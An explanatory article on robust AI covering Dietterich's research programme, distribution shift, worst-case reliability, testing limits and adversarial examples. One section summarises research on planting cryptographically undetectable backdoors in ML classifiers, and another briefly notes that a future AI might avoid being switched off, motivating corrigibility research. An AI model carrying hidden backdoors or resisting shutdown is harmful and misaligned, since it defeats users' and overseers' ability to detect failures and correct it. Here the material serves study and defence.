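# Robust AI: making learned systems reliable where errors are costly

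## What robust AI sets out to achieve

Robust AI is a research programme in computer science that aims to make machine-learning systems dependable enough for work in which an error may kill or injure someone or cause large losses. People build these systems by fitting a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. The programme's best-known advocate is Thomas G. Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University and a pioneer of machine learning. His paper *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence* defines a robust system as one that "remains safe and successful in spite of" problems such as faulty models, failed sensors, changes in the world, human error and cyberattack. Engineers also use the word more narrowly. In the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), robustness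 means accuracy when the input varies within a known range.

### The 2016 address

Dietterich made the case for the programme in his February 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The association's magazine published it in October 2017 as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a title adapted from an essay by Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field. Minsky used to complain that almost any error paralyses an ordinary computer program, whereas a person whose first method fails will find another. Dietterich asked how researchers could narrow that gap.

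Dietterich began with recent progress. Google's speech recogniser got 23 per cent of words wrong in 2013 but only 8 per cent in 2015. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes of object, the error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 6.7 per cent in 2014, counting a system as right if the correct class was among its five best guesses. People could easily tolerate the remaining mistakes as long as such systems chose advertisements or answered questions on a phone. Dietterich was worried about the next set of uses, for which he thought the technology was "not yet sufficiently robust".

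Self-driving cars came first on his list, since computer vision sometimes makes errors no human would make. Surgical robots were moving from steadying a surgeon's hand towards doing parts of eye and knee operations almost unaided. Stock-trading programs act too fast for anyone to check each trade, and they had already magnified swings in the market. Engineers were preparing AI methods to balance wind and solar power on the electricity grid and to prevent blackouts. Autonomous weapons worried him most because a single flaw, copied across a force of robots, could send all of them against the wrong targets. He thought nobody should deploy such weapons without strong guarantees that the human and the robot would be reliable together, and that a treaty banning them would be safer still.

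Accuracy has kept rising since 2016. The National Academies report puts the best ImageNet score at 97 per cent, so the error rate has roughly halved since 2014. But safety-critical systems are commonly required to have an error rate of one in a billion, and three errors in a hundred is thirty million times higher. The comparison is rough, because ImageNet counts errors per photograph while safety standards often count failures per hour, and because engineers can surround a fallible component with other safeguards. Still, more of the same progress is unlikely to close a gap that large. George Pappas, who chaired the report's committee, calls it a "critical gap" in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*.

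### Training, testing and the average

A learned system is essentially a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large neural network has millions or billions of them. In the most common kind of learning, engineers collect examples and give each one a label, which is the right answer, such as "pedestrian" for a photograph of one. A loss function assigns each wrong output a number, which is larger for more serious errors. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the average loss on these examples. This follows the principle of empirical risk minimisation, which is to choose the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples.

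A flexible enough model can reach a low loss on the training examples by memorising them. Engineers therefore test the finished system on examples they held back from training, called the test set. The share it gets right is its average accuracy.

A test score is an average over a particular mix of cases. Statisticians call this mix a distribution, which describes how often each kind of input occurs. If a company gathers its photographs on Californian motorways, sunshine will be common in them and snow rare. The test set normally comes from the same collection and has the same mix, so a good score is evidence that the system works well on Californian motorways. Researchers speak of distribution shift when the mix in use differs from the mix in training. The National Academies report describes a medical imaging system that is trained on patients at a university hospital and then used in a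 hospital for veterans or in a rural district. Conditions that were rare in the first hospital may be common in the second, and the error rate then rises even though the software is unchanged.

Safety engineers start instead with the operational design domain. The term comes from the car industry, and *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, explains it as the operating conditions a driving system is designed for. These include weather, place, time of day and type of road. A car's domain might be dry motorways in daylight. The domain determines which conditions the car must handle, whereas the data distribution only shows how often each one occurs. A child on the hard shoulder is inside the domain even if this happens once in ten million kilometres, and a test set may contain no such case.

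The difference also matters in much simpler systems. Suppose users of a phone app that identifies mushrooms from photographs send in 1,000 pictures one autumn, ten of which show death caps, a deadly species. If the app names the other 990 correctly but labels all ten death caps edible, its average accuracy is 99 per cent. A rival app recognises every death cap but misidentifies 50 harmless mushrooms, about one picture in twenty of each harmless species. Its average accuracy is only 95 per cent, but it is plainly safer to use.

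The rival differs from the first app in its worst-case reliability, which is how well a system performs on the worst input, group or scenario in a stated set. Here the set is species, and the rival's accuracy on its worst species is about 95 per cent, while the first app's is zero. The set has to be stated because the result depends on it. If it consisted of single photographs, one blurred picture would reduce either app's score to zero.

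### What a system must withstand

A system may fail its users for reasons that have nothing to do with rare photographs, and Dietterich named five things that a high-stakes system has to withstand:

- **Operator error.** In surgery or weapons control the person and the machine act jointly, so the design has to allow for the person's mistakes. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, later widened this to the organisation around the machine.
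- **Misspecified goals.** A passenger who tells a car to reach the airport as soon as possible does not want it to break the law or run people over, though a literal reading of the order allows both.
- **Cyberattack.** A system that runs a power grid or a financial market is an attractive target. Dietterich complained that universities studied security separately from AI, and he wanted it to become part of the design.
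- **Errors in the system's model of the world.** A robot may hold a slightly wrong estimate of its own position. Nobody, in his view, can remove every error of this kind.
- **Things the model leaves out altogether.** The robot may have no representation at all of something that is about to affect it.

A model here is any internal description of the world that the system uses to predict and choose. Dietterich spent the rest of the address on errors and omissions in such models. He was most interested in the omissions because they would remain even if engineers dealt with everything else.

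He called the two problems known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are uncertain aspects of the world that the system's model represents. For example, a car's software may include a probability that the pedestrian at the kerb will step out. Errors in the model also count, because a designer who suspects that a figure is wrong can replace it with a range. Unknown unknowns are aspects of the world that the model leaves out. If a mattress slides off a lorry and the car's software has no category for mattresses, none of its probabilities represents the object on the road.

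Dietterich described the history of AI in these terms. From 1958 to 1984 researchers worked mostly on what he called known knowns, such as chess and theorem proving, where the program has every relevant fact and is limited only by computing time. From about 1980 they took up problems like medical diagnosis and learned to handle uncertainty with probabilities. He believed that a third period had begun, in which systems would have to act sensibly in a world containing things they do not represent. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces a summary of his research grant, which explains how such systems would choose actions. A system of the second period picks the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average result according to its own estimates. The systems Dietterich planned would first rule out unsafe outcomes, then maximise utility among the remaining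 actions.

### Why no model is complete

Dietterich argued, for two reasons, that building a fuller model would not get rid of unknown unknowns. The first reason draws on two old problems in AI. The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions an action depends on. Starting a car requires fuel, a charged battery and working parts, and also, in the stock example, no potato in the tailpipe. However long the list grows, someone can think of another condition. The ramification problem is that nobody can list all the consequences of an action.

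His other reply was that a complete model would be a bad thing to have. He summed up the theory of machine learning in a rough proportion:

error rate ∝ model complexity ÷ amount of training data

A more complex model takes more data to fit, so with a fixed number of examples it tends to do worse on new cases. In the slides for a later talk, *Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) concluded that where data are scarce "we must deliberately oversimplify our models". This is the weaker half of the argument, because many neural networks have more parameters than training examples and still do well on new data. Size alone therefore does not have the effect that the proportion suggests. The potato example does not depend on this half of the argument, because a larger model leaves out fewer things but still has no way to list the ones it does leave out.

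### The trouble with the best answer

If every model has gaps, a method that relies completely on its model is dangerous. Dietterich thought that optimisation, the standard method of his field, came close to doing this. Optimisation means writing the goal as a number and searching for the option that makes the number largest within certain limits. The options within those limits form the feasible region. He objected that the method assumes the stated goal is the right one, and that the optimum often lies on the boundary of the feasible region, where he thought the model was most likely to be wrong.

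A haulier wants to send as much cargo as possible across a bridge, and an engineer estimates that the bridge will bear *r* tonnes. If *x* is the load, the problem is to maximise *x* subject to *x* ≤ *r*, and the answer is *x* = *r*. This plan leaves no margin of safety, so it overloads the bridge if the true limit is even slightly below the estimate. Half the load would be safe even with a large error in *r*. In linear programming, where the goal and the limits are all straight-line formulas, the best answer always lies on the boundary. A similar problem arises in training, where the model that fits the examples best has often memorised them, which researchers call overfitting.

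Dietterich contrasted this with evolution, which keeps whatever survives. Organisms carry two copies of most genes and often have several chemical pathways to the same molecule, and populations spread out, so one drought does not kill them all. But the contrast is weaker than he suggested, because he also wrote that one can view evolution as "optimizing robustness". Half of his proposals also keep optimisation but change its objective.

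### Eight proposals

Those proposals were a list of what researchers could offer at the time, and Dietterich called the list incomplete. The first four concern known unknowns, and the last four concern unknown unknowns.

1. Robust optimisation: choose the plan that does best when an imagined adversary picks the worst values for the uncertain quantities.
2. Regularisation: penalise complicated models during training, so that they do not simply memorise.
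3. Risk-sensitive objectives: plan for a tolerable result in the worst outcomes instead of the best result on average.
4. Robust inference: reason with whole sets of probabilities, and prefer conclusions that further evidence is unlikely to overturn.
5. Detection of model failures: notice that the model does not cover a case before acting on it.
6. Causal models: learn what causes what, because causes carry over to new settings better than correlations do.
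7. Portfolios: keep several different methods, so that one may work where another fails.
8. Expansion of the model: go on adding knowledge, and go on testing it, since every addition can bring in an error.

The adversary in the first item also appears in the others in its group. Suppose the haulier's adversary may lower the bridge's limit by up to *B* tonnes. The haulier must then satisfy *x* ≤ *r* − δ for every δ between 0 and *B*, so the best load becomes *r* − *B*. Without the cap *B*, the adversary could lower the limit to zero, and the only safe plan would be not to make the trip. The haulier can solve the problem for several values of *B* to see how much cargo they give up for each extra tonne of safety.

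Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved in 2009 that, for a simple classifier called the linear support vector machine, training with a regularisation penalty gives the same result as training against an adversary who may shift the examples. The size of the penalty equals the total distance the adversary may move them.

Chow and colleagues found a similar equivalence in 2015 for the conditional value at risk, the risk-sensitive objective that Dietterich favoured. It is the average over a fixed share of the worst outcomes, say the worst tenth. In Dietterich's illustration, a planner who maximised this average raised it from 3.06 to 3.94 but gave up much of the possible gain in the best outcomes. The same cautious plan is also the best one against an adversary who tampers with the probabilities in the planner's model. For the worst tenth, the adversary can multiply the probability of any course of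 events by up to ten. Planning for bad luck therefore also protects against errors in the model.

These adversaries can change only what the model includes. The haulier's adversary can weaken the bridge but cannot put ice on the approach road, because the model has no road. Dietterich therefore needed his other four proposals to deal with what a model leaves out, but he had no comparable theorems showing that they protect against it. His strongest numerical evidence was for portfolios, which combine several methods. SATzilla, a program that tries two quick methods on a logic problem and then picks one of seven for the remaining time, solved 92 per cent of the problems in a standard collection, while the best single method solved 80 per cent. But a logic solver can check whether it has found a solution. Dietterich noted that combinations of learned models have no such check, so if five image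 classifiers all agree on a wrong label, their agreement does not reveal the error.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had his own plan for robust AI, came across Dietterich's address only after he and Ernest Davis had published their book *Rebooting AI*. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) called Dietterich's eight suggestions "well worth reading" and noted that he and Davis had also stressed causal models and redundancy.

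### The agenda of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark

A few months before the address, the same magazine published another plan for robust AI, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015). It sets out the research behind an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the physicist Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on the risks of AI. The plan covers economics, law and ethics as well as technical research. The technical part has four headings, and three of them include a question that someone building an AI system might ask.

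| Heading | Aim | The builder's question |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Prove that the system has certain formal properties | Did I build the system right? |
| Validity | Make sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does nothing unwanted | Did I build the right system? |
| Security | Prevent deliberate manipulation by outsiders | (none given) |
| Control | Keep meaningful human control once the system is running | I built it wrong; can I fix it? |

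The form of a verification theorem connects the first two. It states that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the theorem is sound, the system can still do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. In Russell's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, when the requirement should have been a clean floor. It meets its requirement perfectly by endlessly emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt.

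Much of this matches Dietterich's list. The airport trip is a case of a wrong ψ, and cyberattack falls under security. Errors and omissions in the model both make φ false, and if the potato argument is right, φ will never cover everything that can happen. Russell and colleagues accept that designers know only part of a robot's surroundings. One remedy they suggest is to prove that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. Such a proof is useful, but a car that had one could still hit the mattress if its model of the road left the mattress out. The agreement between the two plans is also not entirely independent, since Dietterich commented on a draft of the agenda and Tegmark's institute helped pay for the work behind the address.

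Russell and colleagues differ from Dietterich over proof. They put verification first and point to seL4, an operating-system kernel that its makers checked mathematically against a full specification. None of Dietterich's eight proposals is a method for proving that a finished system meets its requirements. He valued guarantees, but the ones he described concern how a plan or a model is chosen.

Control is the other large difference. Dietterich wanted systems that notice trouble and turn to people for help, whereas the agenda also covers whether people could still correct a system that had reasons to resist. Half of the agenda concerns future machines that might match human beings across most mental tasks. Such a machine might avoid being switched off because it could not then finish its task, and the agenda calls for research on "corrigible" designs, which lack this tendency. Dietterich's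 address is limited to cars, markets and power grids, where machines do harm by misinterpreting the world or their instructions.

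## Why a high average gives no guarantee in the worst case

Suppose a company trains a detector to decide from a camera image whether a pedestrian is in a car's path, and 1 per cent of the company's images show snow on the road. The detector gets every snowy image wrong and every other image right. Its average accuracy is 99 per cent, even though its accuracy in snow is zero. This example is simplified, since real failures are seldom this complete.

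### Training on an average

Empirical risk minimisation gives every training image the same weight. If *h* is a candidate detector and the company has *N* labelled images, the empirical risk of *h* is its average loss on them:

empirical risk of *h* = (1/*N*) × (loss on image 1 + loss on image 2 + … + loss on image *N*)

Training searches for the candidate with the lowest empirical risk. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let *N* be 100,000. The snow-blind detector gets only the 1,000 snowy images wrong, so its risk is 0.01. A detector that gets 1.1 per cent of images wrong in every kind of weather has a risk of 0.011, so training selects the one that fails completely in snow. In practice engineers use smoother loss functions, which also penalise right answers given with little confidence, but they still average the losses.

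A low empirical risk is useful only if it carries over to new images. Theorems called generalisation bounds limit how far the error on new images can differ from the error in training. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the simplest one, which covers a finite collection of *M* candidates and assumes that the training images come independently from a single distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate in the collection satisfies

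|true error − training error| ≤ √( [ln(2*M*) + ln(1/δ)] / 2*N* )

The true error here is the probability of a wrong answer on a new image from the same distribution.

The proof takes two steps. For a detector chosen before seeing the images, the training error is an average of independent results, like the share of heads in repeated coin tosses. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of this average differing from the true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2*N*ε²). But training chooses the detector after seeing the images, and may pick one that did well on them by chance. The second step therefore adds up this probability for all *M* candidates, which gives 2*M*e^(−2*N*ε²). Setting the total equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With a million candidates and 100,000 images, the two errors differ by less than one percentage point with a probability of at least 99 per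 cent.

This guarantee is real but limited. It concerns the expected loss, the average over all images the distribution produces. It holds only with high probability, because any sample may be unrepresentative by chance. It applies only to new images from the distribution that supplied the training set. The snow-blind detector satisfies the bound, since its training error and its true error are both 1 per cent.

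Even a bound on average error is hard to prove for large neural networks. A bound that counts parameters becomes informative only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters, and Zhao notes that many networks in use have far more parameters than examples. Engineers can avoid this problem by using a test set. Once training has finished, there is only one detector to assess, so *M* is 1, and 10,000 test images are enough to estimate its true error to within 1.4 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Better theory or a bigger test set would narrow that margin, but the error being estimated would still be an average over one distribution.

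### When the mix of inputs changes

Now suppose the company sells its detector in a northern city, where 30 per cent of the images show snow on the road. The detector is still wrong on those images and right on the rest, so its accuracy falls from 99 to 70 per cent, even though the correct answer for each image has not changed.

A short calculation gives the general rule. Let *t*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in training and *u*(*x*) its probability in use, and let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the model is wrong on *x* and 0 if it is right. The error in use is the sum of *u*(*x*)*e*(*x*) over all inputs. If every input that occurs in use also had some chance of occurring in training, multiplying and dividing by *t*(*x*) gives

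error in use = sum of *t*(*x*) × [*u*(*x*)/*t*(*x*)] × *e*(*x*)

The bracket shows how much more common the input has become. Replacing it everywhere by its largest value, *W*, can only increase the sum, and what remains is *W* times the error on the training distribution:

error in use ≤ *W* × error on the training distribution

For snowy images the ratio is 0.30/0.01, or 30, and for the others it is 0.70/0.99, or about 0.7. The bound is therefore 30 × 1 per cent, or 30 per cent, which equals the detector's error in the city. The detector reaches the bound because all its mistakes fall where the ratio is largest. If the same number of mistakes had been spread evenly across all weather conditions, its error in the city would have stayed at 1 per cent. The average error is the same in both cases, so a buyer cannot use it to tell which kind of detector they have.

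Engineers who know the ratios can use the equation to forecast the error in a new place. Usually they have to estimate the ratios, which can make the forecast wrong. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) includes a proof that, when no loss exceeds 1, the forecast is wrong by at most the average size of the error in the estimated ratios. For example, an engineer who expected snow in 10 per cent of the city's images would forecast an error of 10 per cent, a third of the true figure.

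The calculation fails if the system in use meets inputs that training could never have produced, because *t*(*x*) is then zero and the ratio has no finite value. Zhao proves that no method of learning from the training data alone can solve this problem. For example, a roadside light might never appear in the training images and might mean "stop" in one country and "go" in another. The learner receives the same data in both countries, so it produces the same system, which must misread the light in one of them, and more data of the same kind would not change this.

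A different bound, by Ben-David and colleagues, still gives a finite answer when the ratio does not. In Zhao's account it has three terms:

error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + discrepancy + λ

The discrepancy is the largest difference, across all pairs of candidate detectors, between how often the two disagree in training and how often they disagree in use. Two detectors that differ only on snow disagree on 1 per cent of the training images and 30 per cent of the city's, which makes the discrepancy 29 percentage points. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single candidate achieves on the two distributions together. If some candidate is correct in all weather, λ is zero and the bound is 1 + 29 = 30 per cent, the same as before.

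When the error on the training distribution is zero, the first bound guarantees zero error in use, provided that *W* is finite, while the second still allows an error of 29 per cent. The second bound's advantage is that engineers can estimate the discrepancy from unlabelled images of the new city. But λ depends on the correct labels there, so they have to assume that one detector could work well in both places.

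### What an average implies about one scenario

A high average does put some limit on the error in each scenario. Let a scenario have a share *p* of the distribution. Its mistakes contribute *p* times its own error rate to the average, and mistakes elsewhere can only add to that. It follows that

error in the scenario ≤ average error ÷ *p*

This is the most extreme case of the shift bound, in which the system is used only in that scenario and every input in it becomes 1/*p* times as common. The table gives the highest possible error rate for two levels of average error.

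| Scenario's share of the data | Average error of 1% | Average error of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.1% | no limit | 100% |

If a scenario's share of inputs equals the average error rate, the system could be wrong on every input in that scenario. An engineer who knew only the average error rate would need it to be at most one in 100 million to be sure of at most 1 per cent error in a scenario that makes up one input in a million.

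The company could measure scenarios separately, for example by testing the detector on a few thousand photographs of snowy streets. It could also train the detector to do well on the worst group instead of on average. Both remedies work only for scenarios that somebody has thought of. A random test set of 10,000 images has about a 1 per cent chance of including a scenario that accounts for one image in a million, so the test is unlikely to reveal it.

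Another solution that follows from the scenario bound is to make the average error so low that the error rate must also be low in every scenario that matters. If a system averages one error per billion inputs, a scenario that accounts for one in a million inputs can have an error rate of at most 0.1 per cent. However, it is hard to find out whether a system has reached such a low average.

### How long a test would have to run

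Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability *q*. The probability that it passes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *q*)^*n*. A tester who sees no failures can reject any *q* that makes this probability less than 5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore the *q* that solves (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *q*, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

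The rule is easy to meet for modest claims. If the company tests a detector on 300 independent snowy images and finds no mistakes, it can put the error rate in snow below 1 per cent. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running at once would still need 34 years, and after a single failure the test would no longer be enough to show that rate.

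Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined this problem in the early 1990s in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software does not wear out, and a program is either right or wrong on each input. Its failures look random because its inputs arrive in a random order. They considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or one in ten billion hours. A system that only just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and one failure would still be too few to estimate the failure rate precisely.

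These figures hold only if the probability of failure stays constant and the trials are independent. If the probability changes during a mission, engineers have to estimate it separately for each stage. A camera that films one street for an hour produces thousands of nearly identical images, which provide much less evidence than thousands of independent trials.

Butler and Finelli looked for shortcuts and found none that worked. The first was to measure how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its bugs, then extrapolate. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But the remaining bugs cause failures less and less often, so it would take about 340,000 years of testing to find the twenty-third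 bug.

Another shortcut was redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system uses the majority answer. If each version errs once in a million executions, and their errors are independent, two will err together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, that is about one system failure in 100 million hours. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the failure rate could be as high as one in a hundred hours, and measuring joint failures directly would take as long as testing the whole system. Knight and Leveson had already tried this with 27 versions of one program and a million test cases, and the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. Neural networks trained on the same photographs, few of which show snow, should be even more likely to share mistakes.

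Littlewood and Strigini shared these concerns in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they still thought their basic message was valid, though cheap computers had by then made very long simulated tests practical. In their view, simulation shifts the doubt to the test harness, which runs the simulation, and the test oracle, which decides whether each answer is right. For the pedestrian detector, the network would have to respond to simulated snow as it would to real snow, and a simulator can produce only the scenarios its designers built into it.

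Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit. The strength of the claim engineers can support depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect about it. A simple protection system that acts a few times a year is much easier to assess than a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second. They criticized regulators more sharply for demanding at most one failure in a billion hours for some aircraft equipment and then accepting good programming practice instead because nobody could demonstrate that rate.

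A test measures average error, no matter how long it runs. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) write a neural network's error as a sum over all inputs, with each mistake weighted by how often its input occurs in operation. They point out that this sum is the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard. The weights can differ between cities, so a test result from one city has to be adjusted using the shift bound before it applies to another.

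### Errors close to almost every input

Besides worst-case scenarios, researchers study the worst case among all inputs within a short distance of a given one. A typical photograph that an image classifier labels correctly has a nearly identical neighbour that it labels incorrectly, called an adversarial example. An adversary who searches for such an example can often find one. In one simple setting, mathematicians can prove that even a small average error makes adversarial examples unavoidable, so they can exist despite high test scores.

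Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, chose an artificial task for which they knew every right answer. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. The point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and a network has to decide which sphere. They trained one on 50 million random points, and it made no mistakes when tested on 20 million more. By the 3/*n* rule, its error rate was below about 1.5 in ten million.

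They then searched for errors deliberately, starting from a random point and moving along the sphere in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's loss. They found points exactly on the inner sphere that the network assigned to the outer one. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error they found was 0.18. Among 10,000 random points on the sphere, the two closest were 1.25 apart.

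Their theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. It assumes that the data spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in *n* dimensions and that the model is wrong on a fixed share μ of it. It assumes nothing about the model. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) ÷ √*n*

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share μ of its area still to come. For an error rate of 1 per cent it is 2.3, and in 500 dimensions the distance is about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a billion raises the first figure only to 6.0 and the distance to 0.27. The average error has improved ten million times, and the errors are less than three times as far away.

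This is because almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a round cap at a pole. But there is so little surface near the pole that a cap with 1 per cent of the area has to extend nearly to the equator, where most points are. Mathematicians proved in the 1970s that if the errors cover the same area in any other shape, the average point is even closer to one.

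The theorem does not apply to a model with no errors, and such models exist for this task. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary between the two classes is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with 500 axes. The network is perfect if every axis is long enough to clear the inner sphere and short enough to stay inside the outer one. It was perfect after training on 50 million points, but after training on one million, most of its axes had the wrong length. The too-long and too-short axes nearly always cancelled out, so the network passed 20 million random tests and had an estimated error rate far below one in a billion, but it still had adversarial examples.

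In another experiment, they started the same network from a perfect solution and continued training it with the usual empirical risk minimisation. The average loss on test data kept falling, while the loss on the worst inputs rose quickly. After 1,000 steps, the search could find errors again. Training had replaced a perfect classifier with an imperfect one because the imperfect one had a lower average loss.

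### Failures that no efficient test finds

In the sphere experiment, a search found errors that random testing had missed. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no efficient search can determine for every model whether it is safe, if standard assumptions of cryptography hold.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The dishonest firm adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key alter an application slightly and get whatever decision they want. In one construction, the classifier behaves normally unless the least significant digits of the numbers in an application contain a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. Even if the bank could run both the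 altered classifier and an honest copy on any applications it chose, it could not find, in any feasible time, a single one on which they differ. The altered classifier would therefore do just as well on the bank's test set.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, for certain simple kinds of network, a bank that outsources training cannot detect a backdoor even if it inspects every parameter and all the training data. If a training method produced perfectly robust classifiers, a malicious trainer could use such a backdoor to produce a classifier with an adversarial example next to every input, and no efficient procedure could tell it from a robust one. The result assumes that the trainer is malicious, that the examiner has limited computing power, and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. It rules out a general, efficient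 test for hidden failures, but it does not show that ordinary models have failures of this kind.

### Real images and honest engineers

The shift bound, the scenario bound and the 3/*n* rule hold for data of any shape, whether or not anyone has sabotaged the system. The snow-blind detector, for example, failed without sabotage. The other two results support more limited conclusions, because photographs are not spheres and most companies do not sabotage their own products.

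Gilmer and colleagues found that their theorem does not carry over to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They constructed an artificial error set that covered 1 per cent of the images and lay an average distance of 6.59 from them. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a model with similar average accuracy to keep its errors about five times as far away.

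Theorems of this kind assume that each class of image spreads smoothly through the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by comparing the same pictures at several resolutions. As the number of pixels grew, each class occupied a rapidly shrinking part of the space. This violates the assumption, so the sphere theorem does not prove that adversarial examples are inevitable in photographs, and a robust classifier may still be possible. Yet adversarial examples became easier to construct at higher resolution for every type of network they tried, including those trained to resist attack. They could not determine whether the cause lies in the data or in the design of the networks.

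One version of the theorem needs no assumption about photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made copies of a real image and added random noise to every pixel. The noisy copies follow a bell curve by construction, so a classical theorem about bell curves applies to them exactly. If the noise has strength σ and the model errs on a share μ of the copies, with μ below one half, at least half the copies lie within σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error.

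They also measured the distance from the clean image to its nearest error. If the boundary between classes is flat, this distance equals σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), where σ is the strength of the noise, μ is the error rate in noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. Most of the networks they tested came close to this value. For noise of strength 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, a small colour image made up of 3,072 numbers, is 5.5 away from the original. An error rate of 1 per cent among such copies therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer to the original. Training on adversarial examples increased the distance to the nearest error and reduced the error rate in noise, so engineers can improve matters by removing errors from a much wider region than the test set covers.

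The objection is stronger for backdoors. An honest company has no reason to hide its model's failures with cryptography, and accidental failures are often easy to find with a search like Gilmer and colleagues'. But a search that finds nothing is still weak evidence that a model has no failures, because they may lie outside the search. A hospital or bank that buys a model from a supplier it does not trust is in a worse position, because the trainer may actually be malicious.

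### What a guarantee would need

A worst-case guarantee replaces "on average" with "for every". Engineers first state a set *S* of inputs. They also need a specification, which is a precise condition that the output must meet, and then a proof that the model *f* meets it everywhere in the set:

for every *x* in *S*, the output *f*(*x*) satisfies the specification

This is the kind of theorem that Russell and colleagues had in mind for verification, with *S* as the assumption about the environment. It does not depend on how often each input occurs, so it still holds if those frequencies change, as long as every input stays inside *S*. One counterexample refutes it, but successful tests can prove it only if they cover all of *S*. That is infeasible even for tiny images, since there are about 10²³⁶ ways to colour a 28 by 28 pixel grid in black and white. Verification therefore requires reasoning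 about all the inputs together.

Each part is difficult for the pedestrian detector. Nobody can define the set of all images of snowy streets in terms of pixels, and the specification would have to define a pedestrian in the same terms. Bensalem and colleagues give the lack of specifications as a main reason why learned components are unlikely to become as reliable as the best conventional software. Engineers often prove a smaller claim instead. They take one photograph with a known label, let *S* be every image that differs from it by at most a small amount in each pixel, and require the detector to give every image in *S* the same label. Such a proof rules out adversarial examples within *S* but does not cover photographs of other streets.

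Proof also becomes harder as networks grow. According to Bensalem and colleagues, existing methods can handle either a limited number of artificial neurons or changes to a limited number of inputs. They doubt that a perfect model exists for any real application, and they recommend statistical guarantees, backed by proofs about how component errors combine in the whole system. That is a reasonable engineering compromise, but the guarantees again depend on a distribution and require long tests. The backdoor result also rules out an efficient method that certifies every robust model and rejects every unsafe one. It still allows slow methods on small networks, and proofs by builders that they carried out the training honestly. The best candidates for proof are systems whose inputs are a few physical quantities, such as the distance, speed and heading of another aircraft, because engineers can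 write down the whole set *S* as a range for each quantity.

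## A stream-insect classifier that meets species it has never seen

Different insects tolerate different pollutants, so a count of the species in a stream is evidence of what has been in the water. The US Environmental Protection Agency surveys stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies every year for this purpose. Field workers collect the insects with a kicknet, and experts identify each specimen at least to its genus, the rank above species. Identification is slow, so Dietterich and his group at Oregon State University trained a computer vision system to identify the insects from photographs.

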